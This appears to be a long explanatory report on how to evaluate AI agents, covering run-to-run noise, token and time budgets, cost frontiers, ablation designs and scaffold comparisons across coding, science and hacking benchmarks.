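Repeated runs on one computer system share its memory limits, speed and software, so their scores can agree closely and still all be too low. Measuring the system's effect on scores requires changing the system, as in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026).

Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container faults. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processing power each task should have. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded these amounts even briefly, while the leaderboard's system tolerated short peaks. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no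 limit than under strict enforcement.

Two effects contributed to this gap. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised success by almost four points. The extra memory let the agent use methods that would otherwise have been impossible. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight limit, this uses up the container's memory before the agent has written any of its solution, though an agent that programs the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

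"Noise" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the second effect. Agents run under generous and tight limits are taking different tests, and more runs under either limit won't bring the scores together. The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the settings are known to match. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for benchmarks like Terminal-Bench, but it is based mainly on tests of Anthropic's own models.

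Other settings can matter more. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because its model service responds more slowly when busy, though it has not measured this. Spreading the repeats over several days would average out some of that variation. Infrastructure problems can also exclude tasks from an evaluation. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for this reason, according to Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks.

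### Newer models, other tasks and higher scores

Bjarnason and colleagues' figures come from one coding benchmark and three open-weight models, two of them closely related. Both scaffolds kept the whole conversation in the model's context. Many commercial products summarize older parts of it instead, which could increase or reduce the variation between runs. The flight-delay experiment used newer models, but they were also open-weight.

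Repeated runs also vary widely on scientific tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents find and operate specialist models for four tasks in astronomy and genomics. They tested 432 configurations, which differed in model, time limit, instructions and other settings, and ran each five times per task. On the three tasks where the specialist outperformed the agent's own model, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeats of the same configuration, even after they excluded runs that barely attempted the task. A set of more similar configurations would have given a higher percentage. Repeats of a configuration nearly always matched in whether the agent made a genuine attempt at classifying DNA sequences, but often differed when the task was to estimate the distances of galaxies.

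Repeated-run data on the strongest closed models is scarcer, partly because the runs are expensive. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 agents on planning and scheduling problems but repeated the full benchmark only for the one running DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested the agents running Claude and GPT models only once each. The best evidence on closed models is probably Rabanser and colleagues' reliability profile, in which even the newer models had low outcome consistency.

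Stronger agents' scores should vary less between runs on tasks they have nearly mastered. Wiedmann and colleagues found that higher-scoring configurations had less variable scores. If task outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of a single pass over 500 tasks is at most 1.0 point for an agent that solves 95% of them, compared with 2.1 points for one that solves 35%. But developers keep replacing benchmarks that agents have nearly mastered with harder ones. On the 74 tasks of Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each solved about a third and finished 0.6 points apart, while the standard deviation of a single pass could be as high as 5.5 points.

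## Experiments that vary the run budget

Researchers have to vary the run budget to find out how GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 would do on Terminal-Bench with twice the time or a tenth of the tokens. More runs at the same budget would only make the agents' existing scores more precise.

### Budget units

Two run budgets that are equal in one unit can be very different in another.

| Unit | What it limits | Why equal limits can be unequal |
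|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Prices per token differ, and some limits count only the text it writes |
| Wall-clock time | Time from start to finish | Model servers and tools differ in speed |
| Money | The bill for the run | Prices change, and providers charge less for text they have stored from earlier turns |
| Turns | Replies from the model | One reply can contain one action or several |
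| Submissions | Answers sent to the grader | Some graders tell the agent whether it was right |

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. On 50 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra both reached the top score of 91.6% in about 127 seconds per task, but Gemini cost $0.11 per task and Astra $0.71. Kimi K3 matched the score of another Astra configuration but took 4.4 times as long.

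A model's settings can rank differently depending on whether the budget is measured in tokens or time. With low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote about 1,600 tokens per task and took 492 seconds. With medium effort, it wrote about 4,100 tokens but took 268 seconds, because it repeated fewer failed actions and averaged 32.5 steps instead of 56. A tight limit on written tokens would therefore hurt the medium setting more, while a tight time limit would hurt the low setting more.

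Published costs depend on how they are calculated, although money seems the natural common unit for a buyer. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) used one standard method to recalculate costs from token counts for 58,197 records from a public agent leaderboard. The leaderboard's own figures differed from these estimates by a factor of up to 11.7.

### A capability curve from one long run

An evaluator can give the agent a large budget, record how many tokens it had used at its first correct submission, and work out what a smaller budget would have produced. They then don't need a separate run for every point on a capability curve. Suppose an agent makes five runs with a limit of 10 million tokens each. Four succeed, after 2, 2.5, 3 and 9 million tokens, and the fifth fails.

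| Budget per run (million tokens) | Success rate (%) | Million tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 20 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 60 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 60 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 80 | 6.6 |

The first two columns give the capability curve. The third is the total number of tokens used, including those of failed runs, divided by the number of successes. This ratio falls while a larger budget produces many new successes, then rises when most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found the same fall and rise on difficult hacking tasks (AISI, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, March 2026).

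McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define the curve for N runs as

success at budget t = (1/N) Σ sᵢ × [κᵢ ≤ t]

where sᵢ is the final score of run i, κᵢ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.

Estimating success rates at smaller budgets by cutting off a long run assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller limit. An agent that is told it has only 2 million tokens may skip its last checks and submit early. Cutting off its 10-million-token run at 2 million would count a failure where the agent could have succeeded, so the estimated success rate would be too low at small budgets. To measure such an agent accurately, an evaluator has to run it separately at each budget.

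### When the agent knows its limit

Studies disagree on how much agents adapt to a known limit. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro made only about 14 searches per question and got 12.6% right. With a limit of 10, it got 10.3% right. When the researchers showed the agent its remaining calls after every tool result, along with advice on how to use them, it got 12.8% right with the same limit of 10. A curve made by cutting off runs of the agent without this information would miss that improvement.

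In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) added a placebo. Their agent ran a small open-weight model and tried to repair each of 136 short programs four times per condition.

| Condition | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No limit apart from a hidden one of 40,000 tokens | 73.5 |
| Limit of 1,532 tokens, not announced | 53.5 |
| Same limit, announced in one sentence | 57.9 |
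| Same limit, with an unrelated sentence of similar length | 60.7 |

Announcing the limit raised success by 4.4 points compared with adding no text, but lowered it by 2.8 points compared with adding an unrelated sentence as a placebo. The 2.8-point difference could be chance. Liu and colleagues had no such placebo, so some of their gain may have come from adding text. The tasks also differed, and the program-repair budget covered only about two attempts, which left the agent little to plan. An evaluator who wants to estimate the whole curve from one long run should therefore check a few points by running the agent with smaller, announced limits.

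### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, ran the broadest budget experiment. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro (both coding), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) and the hard part of HealthBench (medical conversations). All the models used the same simple scaffold.

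Each agent made ten runs per task, for a total of almost 24,000 runs. In five of them, the agent saw after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. On HealthBench, it saw its points instead. In the other five, it was told only that its answer had been saved. When a run's context passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older turns with a summary so the run could continue. A run also ended if a second model judged that the agent kept submitting the same answer.

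The table compares the usual budget in published evaluations with the largest budget in the experiment. For the two coding benchmarks, the usual budget is a range, and the gain is measured from the top of that range. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, calculated from the other columns.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
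|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets above the usual level would improve results on the coding benchmarks only a little. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, though, the gain is small mainly because the budget grew by only 37%. Success there seems to have been still rising with budget about as fast as on Humanity's Last Exam, although a rate based on such a small increase is rough. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

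The shapes of the curves support this reading. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving at the largest budget, as were all ten models in an earlier AISI test on 71 hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens per run. On HealthBench, every model had leveled off within 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, most leveled off between the usual budget and the largest one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. However, the test for "still improving" is lenient. A gain of only 0.3 points from the last doubling of the budget is enough, so a model can pass with two late successes among the 430 runs behind a Terminal-Bench curve.

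Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. They solved harder tasks more consistently, but they didn't always need fewer tokens. A small fixed budget can therefore understate the progress from one generation of models to the next.

The scoring rule somewhat overstates the agents' performance, because a run succeeds if any of its submissions is correct, even if the agent never learned which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission in the runs without feedback, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. A programmer can give an agent this kind of feedback by running a good set of tests, but a person asking a question they can't answer has no way to provide it.

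### Two accounts of the gain on coding tasks

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports figures that look much larger. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two coding benchmarks by about 25%, and raising it to 5 million improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam by about 22%.

The main difference for the coding tasks is the starting point. The 1.3 points for Terminal-Bench are measured from a budget of 7.3 million tokens, which corresponds to the longest time limit of any task, 3.3 hours. The median task allows only 15 minutes, so 1 million tokens is probably closer to what agents usually get, and the July figure describes usual Terminal-Bench runs better than the paper's table does.

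The percentages are also probably relative. A curve of this kind never falls, so on the same runs, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 1 million tokens to the full budget can't exceed the gain from 64,000, which was 11.9 points. The average score at the full budget was about 42%, so a relative rise of 22% would mean a starting score of about 34% and a gain of 7.5 points. A relative rise of 25% on Terminal-Bench would be about 13 points, which fits the rate in the table.

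### Longer tasks need more tokens

The same summary reports agents' 80% time horizon, which is the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On AISI's hacking exercises, the estimated horizon of the best current models rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

Among models from the past year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster from release to release when AISI estimated it at the larger budget. If a horizon doubled every five months at the small budget, it would double about every three months at the large one. A forecast based on a fixed small budget could therefore be wrong about both the current horizon and how fast it is growing.

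This is probably because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task, using 78 of its own exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do. Token use rose with human time in both sets, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

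AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. These figures are rough at best. AISI also fits a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. If tokens grew with human time at that rate, an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, whereas the rule of thumb implies about 1,000 times as many. The comparison includes only tasks that some agent solved, so it leaves out any that need more tokens than any agent was allowed.

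### Timeouts and defective tasks on Terminal-Bench

Time limits have a similar effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found that more than half of the failed runs had reached the time limit. The share was 68% for agents in Anthropic's Claude Code and 18% for those in Google's Gemini CLI.

A run that times out can still pass, because the grader scores whatever the agent has left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs did. In the others, the agent may have needed more time or may have been stuck, so Buchanan and colleagues reran some of the agents with limits of up to 32 times the original.

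Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. With the longest limits, most of that gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus 2 had mostly made the models slower, not less able to solve the tasks. The difference still matters to someone who needs the work done in 15 minutes, but Codex's advantage is mostly speed. The smallest open-weight models also solved more tasks with more time, but they leveled off well below the stronger ones.

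A larger run budget cannot make up for a broken task. According to the same study, version 2.1 repaired 28 tasks, some of which had more than one fault. In 16 of them, the instructions did not match the tests. Twelve had stopped working properly because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. Eight had problems with their environment, such as too little memory.

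The largest improvements came from repairing tests. The share of runs that passed rose from 5% to 80% on a task in which the agent has to write a single file that works as both a C program and a Python program. On three other tasks, where the repair only raised time or memory limits, the share rose by 2 to 12 percentage points. Success rates on version 2.0 are therefore too low for two reasons, faulty tests and tight limits, and a longer time limit would address only the second.

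The repairs also changed how agents compared at different budgets. GLM-5.1 solved eight more tasks on the new version and overtook GPT-5.4, whose result barely changed. The overall ranking of the 19 agents stayed nearly the same, though some moved by up to three places.

### Cost and the frontier

Before these experiments, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that agent evaluations must control for cost. Developers can often raise a score by letting the agent retry or by taking a vote among many answers, so ranking agents by success alone can reward higher spending instead of better design. The researchers ran each agent five times on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and plotted accuracy against cost.

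On such a plot, an agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks at $0.10 per task, B solves 80% at $1.00, and C solves 60% at $0.60. All three are on the frontier, because C is more successful than A and cheaper than B. But a buyer who sent a random 56% of tasks to B and the rest to A would solve about 67% of them at the same average cost as C, so there is no reason to buy C. *AI Agents That Matter* therefore draws its frontier with straight lines between agents, which leaves out any agent that a mixture of two others can beat.

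*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that fewer than a third of the models it tested were on the frontier for a typical benchmark, and that the most expensive model was on it for only one of nine benchmarks. The choice of unit also affects which models are on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for three of eight benchmarks when the leaderboard counted tokens, but for only one when it counted dollars.

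Frontiers also change with task difficulty. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld at less than a sixth of the cost. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Aggarwal and colleagues measured 59.9% for Gemini at $2.91 per task and 75.0% for Astra at $7.39. A buyer with long tasks would have to decide whether the additional 15 points are worth an extra $4.48 per task.

### When more tokens do not help

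Some comparisons seem to show that heavy token use doesn't help or even hurts. In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared agents on 500 coding tasks that go beyond fixing a bug in one project. Scores tended to rise with token use among agents that used few tokens, but leveled off or fell among heavy users. They blame repeated exploration, irrelevant search results and repairs that went in circles.

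Each point on the plot is a different combination of model, scaffold and prompt, so the plot doesn't isolate the effect of the run budget. An agent that is struggling keeps working, so poor performance can cause high token use as well as result from it. The same problem arises when comparing a single agent's runs across tasks, because the agent uses more tokens on hard tasks and also fails them more often.

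The program-repair experiment by Nabi and colleagues shows how misleading such a comparison can be. The small limit lowered success by 20 points, though it also reduced the tokens used per success from about 13,700 to about 1,200. Without the small limit, 144 of 544 runs failed, and 136 of those failed runs continued to the hidden limit of 40,000 tokens, using most of the tokens in that condition. Someone who looked only at the records of these runs might conclude that long runs are a waste.

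More resources also failed to help in some experiments that did vary them. On OSWorld, raising Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning effort from low to medium doubled the time and cost but left the score at 91.6%. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) gave coding agents more time to write software tests that use mock objects, which are simple stand-ins for parts of a program. Many more of the tests ran, but the mocks did not match the real parts' behavior correspondingly better. A grader that checked only whether the tests ran would have reported a much larger benefit.

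According to AISI, extra tokens help most when the agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. That fits the rise on the hacking exercises and the flat curve on HealthBench. It fits SWE-Bench Pro less well, because agents can run code there too, although the usual budget on that benchmark is already large.

### One long run or several short ones

An agent can also divide its budget among several independent attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the full budget with ten runs using a tenth of it each. Splitting the budget raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench, and by only about three percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. Each short run needs enough tokens to make progress, so on Terminal-Bench splitting helped only when the total was at least 5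 million tokens. As with any pass@k figure, the gain is useful only to someone who can identify the correct answer among the attempts.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied tasks with no perfect solution, such as packing shapes tightly, where the grader scores every attempt. They compared a long session with simply starting again many times. If one side makes n independent attempts and the other m, every attempt is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the odds that the first side has the best one are n to m. On the Elo scale that is a lead of

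400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Making ten times as many attempts therefore always adds 400 points. In sessions of up to 100 million tokens, several agents improved faster than this at first, but all of them eventually fell below that rate. From that point, starting a new session is a better use of tokens than continuing. On one packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, so they would produce the better solution about 82% of the time against the single session and 89% against the ten.

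### Matched budgets or each agent's best budget

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at the same budgets, over a wide range. This is the right approach for tracking progress, because otherwise a newer model could appear better only because it had more tokens. But when agents are compared at only one budget, the choice of budget can determine which one scores higher. If agent A solves 50% of tasks at $1 per task and 55% at $10, while agent B solves 40% at $1 and 70% at $10, A scores higher at $1 but not at $10.

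A buyer can give the two agents different budgets and compare A at $1 with B at $10, the best choice at each price. If a solved task is worth $20 to the buyer, A nets 0.50 × $20 − $1 = $9 per task and B nets 0.70 × $20 − $10 = $4. If it is worth $100, A nets $49 and B $60, and the two are equal at $45. The best budget for each agent therefore depends on what a success is worth, and a developer who publishes only its agent's best result has chosen the budget for the buyer. The evaluator should also choose the budget using tasks that don't count toward the final score, because the best of several noisy results tends to be partly luck.

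In a risk assessment, a low score at a small budget is weak evidence that a model is safe, because someone planning a cyberattack may be willing to spend far more than an ordinary customer. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the highest score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Large budgets are expensive mainly because evaluators need many runs. In the March study, a hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550 per model. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the one before.

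Evaluators can save money by stopping each run at its first correct submission and extending only the runs that have not yet succeeded. They can also use fewer tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues cut OSWorld from 295 tasks to 50, which reduced evaluation time by 85% and kept the ranking of agents almost unchanged. But a smaller set gives less precise scores, which makes it harder to tell whether performance is still rising with the run budget.

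## Ablations and scaffold swaps

An agent's score at any budget depends on both the model and the scaffold. A developer who wants to improve the agent can use ablations, which change one part of the agent at a time, to learn which parts of the scaffold are worth their cost. A buyer comparing models can use scaffold swaps, which keep the model and replace all the software around it, to learn how much of a model's lead comes from the scaffold.

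### What removing a part measures

If S(all) is the success rate of the complete agent and S(without A) is its rate after someone removes part A, then

effect of A = S(all) − S(without A)

This is the effect of A in an agent with all the other parts, a particular model and a particular budget. Changing any of these can change the effect.

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) built a small scaffold with three parts that they could switch off separately. With context management, the model summarizes old turns when its input gets too long. With planning, it sees a written plan at every turn. With direct tool access, it sees descriptions of all the tools and doesn't have to search for them. The researchers tested two open-weight models on four kinds of medical task.

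On web browser tasks, such as resolving an insurance denial, the Qwen3.6 agent's score fell from 0.44 to about 0.05 without context management, because the history overflowed the input limit in 67 of 72 runs. But Wang and colleagues had set that limit low enough for summaries to matter. The released products they also tested had more room, and summarization happened in only 2–5% of runs, so removing it could hardly have changed the score.

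Removing planning lowered the GPT-OSS-120B agent's score on the browser tasks from 0.18 to about zero but didn't change the Qwen agent's average. Making the Qwen agent search for its tools tripled its token use on clinical calculations but didn't change its score, so reporting only the score would have hidden the main effect.

### When two parts cover for each other

Suppose a coding agent runs the project's tests before submitting, and a second model reviews its code. These safeguards catch mostly the same mistakes. The table gives the success rate in percent for each combination of the two.

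| | No review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| **No tests** | 50 | 69 |
| **Tests** | 69 | 70 |

Removing either safeguard alone from the complete agent lowers its score by one point, but removing both lowers it by 20. A developer who tested only the single removals might conclude that both safeguards are useless and delete them.

A factorial design avoids this mistake by testing every combination. It also measures the interaction, which is the amount by which one part changes the effect of the other:

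(70 − 69) − (69 − 50) = 1 − 19 = −18

Running the tests adds 19 points without the review but only one with it, so the developer should probably keep only the cheaper safeguard. An interaction of zero would mean that the two effects add up.

Parts can also depend on each other. If an agent scores 70 with both parts but 50 with either one alone or neither, removing either part lowers its score by 20 points. Adding the two losses would attribute 40 points to the pair, which contributes only 20.

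Each added part doubles the number of possible combinations. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tests all eight combinations of three tools for an agent that translates mathematics into the language of the Lean proof checker. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) has four parts and runs only eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that interactions between pairs don't distort the estimated effect of any single part. However, this design can't separate the interaction of two parts from the interaction of the other two. Two of the parts run the same file checker, one automatically and one when the agent asks for it, so switching off one part leaves some of that part's function in place.

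The parts of a real agent's scaffold don't always interact strongly. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts on questions that require facts from several articles. A formula that gives each part one fixed effect predicted 87% of the variation in combinations left out of the fit. Adding terms for all ten pairs lowered this to 75%. However, the larger formula has 16 terms to fit from only 32 averages, so one or two real interactions could still exist.

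Removing parts of a system one at a time can't show whether its gains come from the parts acting together or from each helping separately. *NoeVera* (2026) describes a system that combines stored knowledge with experiments and scores 0.80. Removing any one part lowered the score by at most 0.03, but replacing the whole process that coordinates the parts lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12. The paper attributes the gains to parts acting together, but parts that each help a little on their own could produce much the same gap, since the losses from removing the system's four groups of search methods one at a time already add up to 0.10.

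### What to hold fixed

Both versions of the agent need the same tasks, run budget and number of runs. The budget should stay the same even when the removed part used tokens of its own. If a reviewing model normally uses a fifth of the tokens, for example, the agent without it should be able to use that fifth for something else. Otherwise one agent has more resources than the other, and the comparison is unfair. Wang and colleagues count the tokens used for summaries toward the run's budget for this reason.

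Tuning effort is harder to equalize. Developers usually tune an agent's instructions with every part in place. If they then remove the planning tool but leave an instruction to update the plan, the agent may waste steps looking for the tool, and the measured loss will include the effect of those wasted steps. In Wang and colleagues' scaffold, switching off planning also removes the related instructions and reminders. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) likewise uses a scaffold built from scratch, because many existing ones tie design choices together too closely to vary them separately. Ideally, the developer would also retune the reduced agent for as long as they tuned the full one, using tasks that don't count toward the result.

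The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the removed part. Suppose an agent that receives a short lesson from earlier attempts solves more tasks than an agent that starts with nothing. Jarmak points out that the benefit might come from the lesson or from any useful text copied from those attempts. Testing a third version that receives the raw record of the attempts can separate these explanations. If it does as well as the version with the lesson, the earlier information helps, but writing the lesson adds no measurable benefit.

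Ablation results justify ranking an agent's parts only if the score drops from removing them differ significantly from one another. *YouRA* (2026) removed four parts of a research agent, one at a time, across three models and ten tasks. Every removal lowered the score by a statistically significant amount, but none of the differences between those drops was close to significant. The results support keeping all four parts, but not ranking them by importance.

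### One hand-built workspace and many machine-built scaffolds

Hua and colleagues give an agent office documents in two forms, the original files and a searchable text version. Their ablation removes one form at a time. The model, instructions, grader and limit of 250 tool calls stay the same, and most agents attempt each task three times. The table shows two of the results, the percentage of correct answers for the bulletins and the average score out of 100 for the projects.

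| Tasks and model | Both forms | Originals only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about US Treasury bulletins, GPT-5.4 | 64.7 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| Consulting, banking and legal projects, GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.1 | 41.1 | 32.9 |

Removing the text version lowered scores more on the bulletins, where the difficulty is finding the right page among some 700 documents, while removing the originals lowered them more on the projects, where the agent often has to work on the files themselves. Pairing the comparison by task reduces the margin of error on the 12.1-point loss on the bulletins from about 12 points to 7.6.

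No version of the agent lacks both forms. Such an agent would presumably answer very few of the bulletin questions, so each form can largely substitute for the other, and the losses of 12.1 and 6.1 points from removing one form at a time greatly understate the value of access to the documents.

The ablation also helps to interpret a much larger gap between two scaffolds. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Hua and colleagues' agent scored 63.9% on the bulletins, while the same model had a published score of 29.3% in another scaffold that searched a text version. Hua and colleagues' agent scored 54.9% with only the text version, so access to the originals accounts for nine points of the 34.6-point gap. The rest comes from other differences between the two systems.

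In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new scaffold for each of 292 tasks in which an agent has to discover a scientific law through experiments. They froze these scaffolds and repeated every task without the controller, which manages the stages of the work and the tools available in each. They then repeated the tasks without the memory and context parts. Each task had one run per condition.

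Without the controller, the Gemini 3.6 Flash agent's score fell by 13.4 points (interval 8.2 to 18.5). The intervals for the other five results, which covered this model and two others, all included zero. GPT-OSS-120B's score rose by 3.4 points without memory and context, but this could easily be chance.

These results should be read differently from Hua and colleagues' because the removed part varied between tasks. One controller might schedule experiments while another manages the final submission, so the 13.4-point loss averages over many different parts that share a name. Freezing the scaffolds also prevented GPT-5.6 Sol from compensating. If it had written new scaffolds without controllers, it might have put similar rules into the instructions and lost much less. Qian and colleagues' result therefore measures how much the finished agents depend on their controllers, which is useful to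 someone who might have to switch one off, but not how well an agent designed without a controller could do.

### Swapping the whole scaffold

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from the GAIA benchmark, with three attempts per question. In ReAct, the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second scaffold divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that can send the answer back. In the third, the model writes a plan and then carries it out.

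The largest reported gap is 28 points, on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The 84% leaves out 43 of that scaffold's 258 attempts because a software fault disrupted them. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, and counting them as successes raises it to 31.

The gap also can't be attributed to the scaffold's structure alone, because ReAct had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it had no text editor. Starace acknowledges this and treats the comparison between the other two scaffolds, which had identical tools, as the clean one. On the harder questions, Opus did about equally well in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 did at least 20 points better with the rater, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did 11 points better with the simple plan. A developer who tested only one of these models would have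 drawn the wrong conclusion about another.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. The largest difference between scaffolds for the same model was 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each combination had only 15 tasks and one run per task, so the difference is four tasks. If every run had a 50% chance of success, the difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of 0.18, and the experiment allows 18 such comparisons, any of which could be large by chance. The scaffolds accounted for more of the variation than the models did (2.9% against 0.8%), but with four scaffolds and only three models, chance alone would tend to produce that order. The researchers treat the figures as rough estimates, and on their own the figures are very weak evidence.

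Scaffolds may differ more in token cost than in success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), changing the scaffold moved the success rate by at most eight percentage points but changed the token cost by a factor of 40.

### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that it often does, for long tasks and models of similar ability. A model receives only what the scaffold puts in its context, and it can correct an error only if the scaffold reports that error. A better model may make fewer errors, but they argue that recovering from them depends on the scaffold.

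The experiment tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination of model and scaffold. The minimal scaffold has no retries, summaries or checks. The improved one summarizes old steps and retries failed tool calls, and the full one adds self-checks and a way to return to an earlier state. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

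| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues compare the two influences by calculating the variance along each row, which comes from the scaffold, and the variance down each column, which comes from the model. The scaffold variance averages 18.5 and the model variance 2.4, a ratio of 7.8.

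The improvement from the minimal to the full scaffold is fairly convincing. It is between 8.5 and 13 points for all three models, and a larger token budget can't explain it, because the full scaffold used fewer tokens with every model.

The ratio is much less informative, because the researchers picked models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and deliberately built different scaffolds. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every scaffold, the ratio would have been about 0.2. If they had left out the minimal scaffold, which few companies would use, it would have been about 3.3. Their thesis covers only models of similar ability, but models chosen for similar scores will naturally differ little.

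The paper also counts six reversals in the ranking of two models, out of a possible nine. Some of these depend on a difference of half a point, which is half a task, and the paper gives no intervals. The two runs of each combination always scored within one point of each other. If these agents had varied as much as those in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, repeat runs on 100 tasks would typically have differed by almost five points. Either the agents were unusually consistent or the runs were not fully independent.

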